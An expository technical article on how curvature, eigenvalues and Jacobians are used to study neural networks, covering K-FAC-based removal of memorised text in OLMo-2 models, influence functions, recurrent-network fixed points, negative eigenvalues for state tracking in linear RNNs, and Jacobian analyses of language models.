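A weight matrix $W$ turns activations $a$ into outputs $Wa$. If $g$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to those outputs, adding a small matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ changes the log-probability by about $g^\top \Delta a$. The Fisher information matrix measures curvature as the average square of this change over inputs and over answers sampled from the model's predictions, so it needs no labels. It has no negative eigenvalues because it leaves out the part of the loss's Hessian that can have them.

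Now let $\Delta = uv^\top$, which reads along a unit input direction $v$ and writes along a unit output direction $u$. Its curvature is the average of $(g\cdot u)^2 (a\cdot v)^2$. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, treats the two squares as unrelated and multiplies their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u)^2 (a\cdot v)^2\big] \approx (u^\top G u)(v^\top A v), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

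$A$ and $G$ are the covariance matrices of the activations and gradients, without the mean subtracted. Their Kronecker product, $G \otimes A$, approximates the Fisher matrix and contains every entry of $G$ multiplied by every entry of $A$. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then $u_i v_j^\top$ is an eigenvector of the product with eigenvalue $\lambda_i \mu_j$. For a 3,072 by 768 weight matrix in GPT-2 Small, the exact Fisher matrix has 5.6 trillion entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have 10 million.

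For a small example, take

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ is a sum of four components, each with a coefficient $u_i^\top W v_j$:

| Output direction | Input direction | Curvature | Share of total | Coefficient in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | 4 × 3 = 12 | 60% | 2.83 |
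| $(1,0)$ | $(1,-1)$ | 4 × 1 = 4 | 20% | 1.41 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 15% | 1.41 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5% | −1.41 |

Deleting the flattest component changes the second row of $W$ from $(0,2)$ to $(1,1)$, so $W$ now sends $(1,-1)$ to $(2,0)$ instead of $(2,-2)$. The matrix still has rank 2, because the deletion removes one connection between an input direction and an output direction, whereas truncating an SVD removes an input direction altogether.

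### Sharp alone, flat on average

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, since a small change to the right weights makes the model forget it. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found similarly that, when memorisation began in image generators, the loss was more sharply curved on the training images a model copied than on those it didn't. These findings might suggest that memorisation occupies the sharpest directions in the weights.

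Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that averaging over data reverses this. Suppose one memorised example out of 1,000 depends on a direction that has curvature 100 for that example and 0 for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that every example uses, with curvature 1 for each, averages 1. The memorised example's direction is therefore 100 times sharper than the shared one for that example, but 10 times flatter on average. Fisher curvature is never negative, so averaging can only dilute it, although Merullo and colleagues write that such directions "largely cancel" in the average.

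### Removing the flattest components

Merullo and colleagues tested this on the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, whose training data is public. They estimated $A$ and $G$ for the MLP matrices from about 20 million tokens, ranked the components by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, and kept the top ones until they made up a chosen share of the total curvature. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best results came from keeping 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The ranking does not include each component's coefficient, although deleting a component with a larger coefficient changes the predictions more.

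They counted a training passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested well-known historical quotations, for which the model had to produce the last eight tokens. For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns which individual weights to switch off to raise the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. They also tried deleting the smallest singular values in layer 21, which requires no activations or gradients. The table gives results for the larger model.

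| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The quotations are the better test because no method was trained or tuned on them. At similar perplexity, the K-FAC edit suppressed them much more than BalancedSubnet. But the SVD edit did almost as well, so most of the effect in this model doesn't seem to require curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular directions may happen to line up with the main directions of the activations, though they didn't check. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the smaller model, where 28% of quotations survived the K-FAC edit, compared with 40% for the SVD edit.

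Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If an edit gave each token an independent 7% chance of changing, only 3% of 48-token passages would survive intact. A low recitation score therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information. When the researchers perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length that the K-FAC model recited rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have erased the memories, and expect that further training could bring some back.

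The results were stronger in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Editing its first and last MLPs reduced the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. It then labelled 66.5% of those images correctly, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. An SVD edit removed as many wrong labels but raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

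### Which abilities survive

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7-billion-parameter model on other tasks. The table shows a selection of the accuracies, in percent.

| Task | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
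| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |

The K-FAC edit mostly preserved the model's logical reasoning but worsened its factual recall and arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model set out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The small gains in logic may be due to chance, since each logic test had only about 250 questions. BalancedSubnet preserved factual recall and arithmetic much better, so it may be the better choice for someone who has a list of passages to remove.

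The activations partly explain the pattern. Arithmetic problems produced stronger activations than ordinary text did along the flat directions that the edit removed. Questions that came with the relevant fact activated those directions much less than memorised text did.

### Memorisation or rare use

Curvature alone can't show whether a flat direction stores a memorised passage or performs a general computation that few inputs need. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues did the work, describes low-curvature directions as holding memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns". The results for facts fit this broader description. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. The damage to arithmetic is therefore weak evidence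 that the model had memorised its sums, because it might use a precise general method that few tokens in the sample required.

The order in which abilities failed may not be specific to curvature either. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) applied seven kinds of damage to models with up to 32 billion parameters. Abilities failed in a similar order each time, and pruning and quantisation removed rare answers first. The format of the answer mattered as much as the task, which makes it harder to compare multiple-choice logic questions with free-form calculations. Answer format is less of a concern in two of the OLMo-2 comparisons, which still show the expected difference: TriviaQA with and without a source text, and mathematics against computer science within MMLU-Pro. Deleting random components until perplexity reached the same level would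 be a useful further control.

Edits that don't use curvature can also suppress recitation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed about 61% of the attention heads in GPT-2 XL, choosing heads that seemed redundant on Wikipedia text. The model then reproduced 315 memorised sequences, down from 5,590. Perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.2, but this was measured on the same benchmark used to choose the heads.

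An edit may work best in different layers from those where the model stores the memory. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that the lower layers of Pythia models were most involved in memorisation. The OLMo-2 edit, by contrast, worked best in later layers.

### What the approximation leaves out

K-FAC may exaggerate how flat rarely used directions are. Suppose that $a\cdot v$ and $g\cdot u$ both equal 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on all others. The true curvature is $0.01 \times 100 \times 100 = 100$. K-FAC averages each square separately, gets 1 for both, and multiplies them to estimate a curvature of 1. A direction that matters only for a few memorised passages could easily have this pattern, and K-FAC would rank its curvature far too low.

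A variant called EK-FAC keeps the same eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly, which would give the correct value of 100. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that wrongly scaled eigenvalues were the largest source of K-FAC's error in most settings it tested on small digit classifiers. EK-FAC still can't correct errors in the eigenvectors, and both methods ignore interactions between layers.

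Memorised and general computation can also be separated without the K-FAC approximation. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier whose training set included 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only the top 45 or so eigenvectors in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more eigenvectors, so no cut-off separated the two.

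The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the real photographs had wrong labels. One of the later layers separated memorised labels from general knowledge well when Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images, but less well when they included the mislabelled ones. This makes the method harder to apply when nobody knows which labels are correct.

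They also trained a small transformer to infer linear rules. Like the models Carroll and colleagues studied, it generalised before it memorised. Keeping only the sharpest directions in its second MLP recovered about half the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to any other component made the model worse on both old and new rules.

A linear model that they solved exactly shows how useful information can end up among the flat directions. It has $n$ training examples, $r$ useful features, and $d$ useless features with variance 1 that the model can use to memorise wrong labels. A useful feature stands out from the useless ones only if its variance exceeds

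$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}} .$$

With $d = 100$ and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. A signal planted in a random matrix has the same kind of threshold. The eigenvectors for weaker features mix with the noise, so deleting the flat directions removes both the weaker features and the noise. When few labels were wrong, keeping every direction gave the best predictions.

### Learning in flat directions

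*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) restricts fine-tuning to combinations of the flattest input and output directions, which it finds using K-FAC estimated from 256 samples of web text. Models trained this way learned mathematics and coding competitively and retained more general knowledge than models trained with the other methods tested.

This is compatible with the damage that the memorisation edit did to facts, because a small addition can change the predictions much less than deleting what is already there. In the 2 by 2 example, K-FAC predicts that adding 0.1 to the flattest component's coefficient would change the predictions by 0.005, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while deleting the component would change them by 1. Still, 256 samples can't cover many rare facts, so it would be sensible to test those separately.

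### Influence functions

The other main use of the K-FAC eigenvectors is to estimate which training examples led to a particular output. An influence function approximates how the loss on a query $q$ would change if the model were retrained without an example $z$:

$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

With K-FAC in place of the Hessian $H$, this becomes a sum over components, where each term is the product of the two gradients' coefficients divided by $\lambda_i\mu_j$. In the 2 by 2 example, the same agreement between the gradients counts 12 times as much along the flattest component as along the sharpest. Researchers often add a constant to the eigenvalues so that the flattest directions don't dominate the sum.

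Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these estimates find the right examples. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, and kept the queries that only the model trained with them got right. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

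In the model trained on the most text (5.6 billion tokens), K-FAC was the best of three approximations for all four grammatical constructions. Up to 86% of the top sentences were correct for phrases such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% were correct for reflexives such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. Results for reflexives were considerably better in models trained on less text. For facts, no approximation exceeded 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer, while 66% mentioned just one of them. Some of these single mentions may be real influences, since a model can learn to favour an answer simply because it is common.

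Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from correcting the eigenvalues, whereas Hong and colleagues found that EK-FAC improved influence estimates. The experiments differed in scale, and Sindlinger and colleagues also compressed the gradients before applying K-FAC, so it remains unclear how much the correction helps for language models.

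## Analysing maps applied repeatedly across layers or time steps

Gradient descent near a minimum multiplies the error by the same factor at every step, so that factor determines whether the error shrinks or grows. Recurrent networks similarly repeat a map, using the same weights to update a state vector after each token they read. A transformer passes its residual stream through many layers, but each layer has its own weights, so the eigenvalues of the separate layers are a much poorer guide to whether the stream grows or shrinks overall.

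### Powers of a single matrix

If $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$, then $A^k v = \lambda^k v$. After 50 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves about 0.005 of the original component, while an eigenvalue of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117. If $A$ has enough eigenvectors, then

$$A^k = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, r_i\, \ell_i ,$$

with the same right eigenvectors $r_i$ and left eigenvectors $\ell_i$ at every step. Singular values have no such formula. $A$ sends its first input direction to its first output direction, but the next step starts from that output direction, which $A$ may treat quite differently.

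The same arithmetic makes recurrent networks hard to train. Training sends a gradient backwards through the time steps, and each step multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of the update. If that Jacobian were always the same and its largest eigenvalue were 0.9, very little of the gradient would remain after 50 steps, and the network would learn almost nothing about how early tokens affect later ones. This is the vanishing gradient problem. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, the gradient would explode instead.

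Eigenvalues describe only the long run, however. Take

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^k & 10k \times 0.9^{k-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^k \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but the top right entry rises to about 39 after nine or ten steps. It is still 2.9 after 50 steps and doesn't fall below 1 until step 63. At each step the second coordinate adds to the first, initially faster than the first coordinate decays. This transient growth can't happen with a normal matrix, whose largest gain after $k$ steps is the $k$th power of its largest absolute eigenvalue. In a real network, a temporary 39-fold increase could push the state so far that the linear approximation fails before the decay begins.

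### Products of different matrices

When the matrices differ, their separate eigenvalues may say nothing about the product, even in the long run:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each factor has only zero eigenvalues, and applying it twice gives zero. But the product has an eigenvalue of 4, so applying the pair ten times multiplies the first coordinate by over a million.

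Layers in a network are a case of this kind. Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, gives a general formula for the Jacobian of a simple feedforward network. With three layers, it is

$$J = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 ,$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of layer $i$'s non-linear function at the current input. For ReLU, the slopes are 1 for active neurons and 0 for the rest. The factors therefore depend on the input, and would differ between layers even if all the weight matrices were the same.

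To find how much a small change can grow, we need the singular values of the whole product. Multiplying the largest singular values of the layers gives only an upper limit. If two layers each have gains of 10 and 1 and both amplify the same direction, the largest gain of the product is 100, but if the second layer amplifies the other direction, it is only 10. Farid found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch small changes more, but this is partly offset because the directions that consecutive layers stretch become less aligned.

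Dynamical systems researchers describe growth with Lyapunov exponents, which are average growth rates over infinitely many steps. A transformer has at most about 100 layers, so only finite-time versions apply. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define them as

$$\chi_i = \frac{1}{T}\ln s_i ,$$

where $T$ is now the number of layers and $s_i$ is a singular value of the full $T$-layer Jacobian. For ten steps of the matrix with eigenvalues of 0.9, the largest exponent is 0.37, which indicates growth. The long-run value is $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$, which indicates decay.

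Published work sometimes confuses eigenvalues with singular values. In *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, Vo and Tong (2025) report a "spectral radius" of about 15 to 45 for the middle layers of GPT-2. A spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue, but their formula uses singular values, so these numbers measure the most a map can stretch a vector in one application and don't show what would happen if it were repeated. They also define "eigenvalue decay" as the second singular value divided by the first, and interpret the higher values in attention blocks as a sign that attention concentrates on fewer directions, although a higher ratio means less concentration.

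### Finding fixed points in recurrent networks

A recurrent network's update is non-linear, so no single matrix describes it everywhere. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding the states where the network stands still, called fixed points, and linearising there, which means replacing the update with its Jacobian. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and record its states.
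2. From many of these states, minimise $q(x) = \frac12\|F(x)\|^2$, where $F(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes while the input stays constant. A fixed point has $q = 0$. Points where $q$ is merely very small, called slow points, are often just as useful.
3. Compute the Jacobian at each point, along with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
4. Use the eigenvalues to classify each mode, the pattern of activity along an eigenvector.

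| Behaviour of the mode | Network with separate steps | Network in continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Fades | Absolute value below 1 | Negative real part |
| Persists | Eigenvalue near 1 | Eigenvalue near 0 |
| Grows | Absolute value above 1 | Positive real part |
| Rotates | Complex pair | Complex pair |

Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, while language networks update in discrete steps. An eigenvalue of zero means that a memory lasts in continuous time but vanishes after one step in discrete time, so anyone who confuses the two settings will misread how long the network remembers.

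Their simplest example has two variables, with $\dot x_1 = (1-x_1^2)x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = \frac12 x_1 - x_2$, where the dots mean rates of change. At the fixed point $(0,0)$ the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 0.37 and $-1.37$. The state approaches this point along one direction and leaves it along the other, which makes it a saddle. At the other two fixed points, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1,-0.5)$, both eigenvalues are $-1$, so nearby states settle there. The saddle lies on the boundary between the states that end up at one and those that end up at the other.

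Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to store three bits. Eight stable fixed points held the eight possible memories, and saddles with one unstable direction lay between them. When the researchers gradually strengthened an input pulse, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then switched to the other memory. This is good evidence that the saddles control the switching. Two other fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so a fixed point isn't necessarily part of the mechanism.

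A second network produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. Each frequency had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with one unstable complex pair of eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency. A third network averaged the last two numbers it had received. It had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, enough to store both numbers, with two eigenvalues near zero at each point.

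### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Neutral words hardly moved the state, while positive words pushed it towards one end of the curve and negative words towards the other.

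The linearised network shows how this works. If $J_{\text{in}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the input, a word $x$ that occurred $k$ steps earlier contributes

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^k\, r_i\, \big(\ell_i \cdot J_{\text{in}}x\big)$$

to the current state. For the slowest mode, positive and negative words had opposite effects through the left eigenvector, and the right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points.

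An eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives a memory length $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$, the number of steps in which a decaying mode shrinks to about 37% of its size. Here the slowest mode had $\tau \approx 1{,}000$ tokens, or an eigenvalue of about 0.999, and the next two had $\tau \approx 100$. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that distance, the slowest mode keeps 84% of a word's effect and the next two each keep about 17%, while a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps about one part in 100 million.

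Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in nearly every combination they tried of four architectures and three datasets. It amounts to counting positive and negative words, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". A later paper, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), studied a toy task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. Besides the mode with an eigenvalue near 1, the network had faster-decaying modes for these two words.

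The linear description is also only local. Approximating each step with the Jacobian at the nearest fixed point gave an error of about 10% per step, but the errors accumulated over many steps and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the full network, so the linearised network's poor result came from errors in the approximation.

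### Why state tracking needs negative or complex eigenvalues

Some newer recurrent models, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, need no linearisation because their updates are already linear in the state:

$$H_t = A(x_t)\, H_{t-1} + B(x_t).$$

The current token determines the matrix $A$. In the standard versions, the eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the state from exploding but also limits what the model can compute.

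The simplest example is parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A single number $h$, starting at 0, is enough to track it. A 0 leaves $h$ unchanged, and a 1 replaces it with $1-h$, which multiplies $h$ by $-1$ and adds 1. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes through 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 correctly indicates an odd count.

If the multiplier were 0.9 instead, each 1 would replace $h$ with $0.9h + 1$. A run of 1s would give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. After 200 steps, consecutive values would differ by less than a billionth and be stored as the same 32-bit number, so $h$ would no longer indicate whether the number of 1s was odd or even. With a multiplier of 1, $h$ would count the 1s, but it would grow without limit and the model would still have to compute whether the count was odd.

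Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a linear recurrent model with finite precision can compute parity for lists of any length only if some layer has a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. Earlier work had proved this only for diagonal matrices, the kind Mamba uses.

Counting in threes requires complex eigenvalues. If the input repeats the same token and all the eigenvalues are real, the state eventually alternates between at most two values, which is too few. A rotation by 120 degrees would work because it returns to the start after three steps. Its eigenvalues are $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$.

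DeltaNet can produce rotations by multiplying matrices that have only real eigenvalues. Once the range of eigenvalues extends to $-1$, its matrices include reflections, which have eigenvalues of 1 and $-1$. Reflecting across one line and then across another at 60 degrees to it gives a rotation by 120 degrees. Mamba can't do this, because the product of real diagonal matrices is another real diagonal matrix.

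Grazzi and colleagues extended the range in both models with a small change to the formula for $A$ that required no extra computation. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. Each entry is the best score from three runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing.

| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
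|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

The theory predicts the larger improvement for DeltaNet on modular arithmetic. In another test, models had to track the order of five items as pairs swapped places. Each swap is a reflection, and a single DeltaNet layer with the extended range learned the task fully.

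The benefits for language are less clear. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably with the extended range, and DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better, but overall validation perplexity was slightly worse. Training is stable because no matrix in these models has a singular value above 1, so no product of them can lengthen a vector. Grazzi and colleagues point out that some tasks need the state to be reset, which diagonal matrices do more efficiently than reflections. They cite Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 as newer models that combine the two kinds of matrix.

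### Jacobians of trained language models

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians of three language models to measure how many directions of change at the first layer affect the final one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's Jacobian had an effective rank of about 436, but the product of all 32 had an effective rank of about 7. In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the effective rank of the full product from about 326 to 42. They kept only 512 singular values while multiplying, so the figure before training may be too low and the real drop larger.

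They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive, but effective rank depends on the relative sizes of the gains. For example, a matrix with one gain of 200 and 4,095 gains of 1 has an effective rank of about 3, even though it shrinks no direction. The result shows that Llama amplifies a few directions far more than the others, though the others might still carry information.

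To test whether the eigenvalues caused the concentration, they wrote each Jacobian in Schur form and removed the part above the diagonal. This made the matrices normal without changing their eigenvalues, and Llama's effective rank rose from 7 to 45. Doubling that part instead lowered the rank to 2.5. Removing it from the untrained OLMo's Jacobians had almost no effect. Much of the concentration therefore depends on non-normal structure that the models learned, which can't be detected from the eigenvalues alone.

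The skip connection also affects how to interpret a layer's eigenvalues, because it adds the identity to the Jacobian of the layer's update, which adds 1 to every eigenvalue. In late layers, the added identity makes the Jacobian look nearly symmetric. But after subtracting it, Fernando and Guitchounts found little overlap between the leading input and output directions at any depth.

They passed each token's activation through the layer alone, with no other tokens to attend to. Softmax over a single token always gives an attention weight of 1, so the QK circuits had no effect on these Jacobians. In real text, changing one token can also redirect attention, an important effect that their measurements leave out.

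### Linear maps that reproduce a single output

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the non-linear part of each activation function at the values they take for a given text. The rest of the model is linear, and its "detached Jacobian" reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

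For example, the function $x/(1+e^{-x})$ equals 1.762 at $x=2$. Its ordinary slope there is 1.091, and multiplying this by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.762. The detached version holds $1/(1+e^{-x})$ constant at 0.881, so its slope is 0.881, and $0.881 \times 2$ gives exactly 1.762. But if $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, which matches the ordinary slope, while the detached slope gives a rise of only 0.088. A detached Jacobian therefore describes how a model assembled one output, and an ordinary Jacobian describes how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

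Many matrices send a given input to a given output, so reproducing the output exactly isn't strong evidence on its own. The singular vectors are more informative. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the leading output singular vectors decoded to tokens such as "most" and "one", and the input singular vectors to "bridge" and "Marin". In the early layers the tokens were unintelligible.

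Golden warns that the matrix is extremely different even for nearby inputs and has to be recomputed for every text. In a pilot experiment, he nevertheless applied a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" to other prompts, and Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix can therefore impose a concept on another text, but the experiment doesn't show that it approximates what the model normally does there.

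### Applying a linearisation to other inputs

Jacobians at different inputs can have similar singular values but different singular vectors. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found highly similar normalised spectra for Gemma-2-2B across randomly chosen inputs. The leading output subspaces were less similar. In one comparison, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. Findings about how concentrated a layer's gains are may therefore hold for many inputs, but the direction it amplifies needs checking on each kind of text. A simple check is to change the activations by a realistic amount on new texts and compare the actual change in output with the change predicted from the Jacobian.

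Averaging Jacobians over many inputs can hide large effects, because effects with opposite signs cancel. If a direction changes the output by $+10$ in half of all contexts and $-10$ in the other half, its average effect is zero, so it looks less important than a direction that always contributes $+1$. Ostrow and colleagues studied this for the Jacobian lens, an interpretability tool from Anthropic that averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last layer over contexts and later token positions. They show that the gain of the averaged matrix along a direction is the product of the effect's average size, its consistency across token positions and its consistency across contexts.

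In four open models, the leading directions of the lens scored higher than random directions on all three measures. A high gain in the average Jacobian is therefore good evidence of a consistent effect, but a direction with a low gain may still matter in a particular text. The singular values of individual Jacobians also differed clearly from those of the average. Fernando and Guitchounts found that about 98% of eigenvalues are complex, but they used the average of 1,000 Jacobians at each layer. Repeating the calculation on individual Jacobians would show whether the model applies the same rotations to real inputs.
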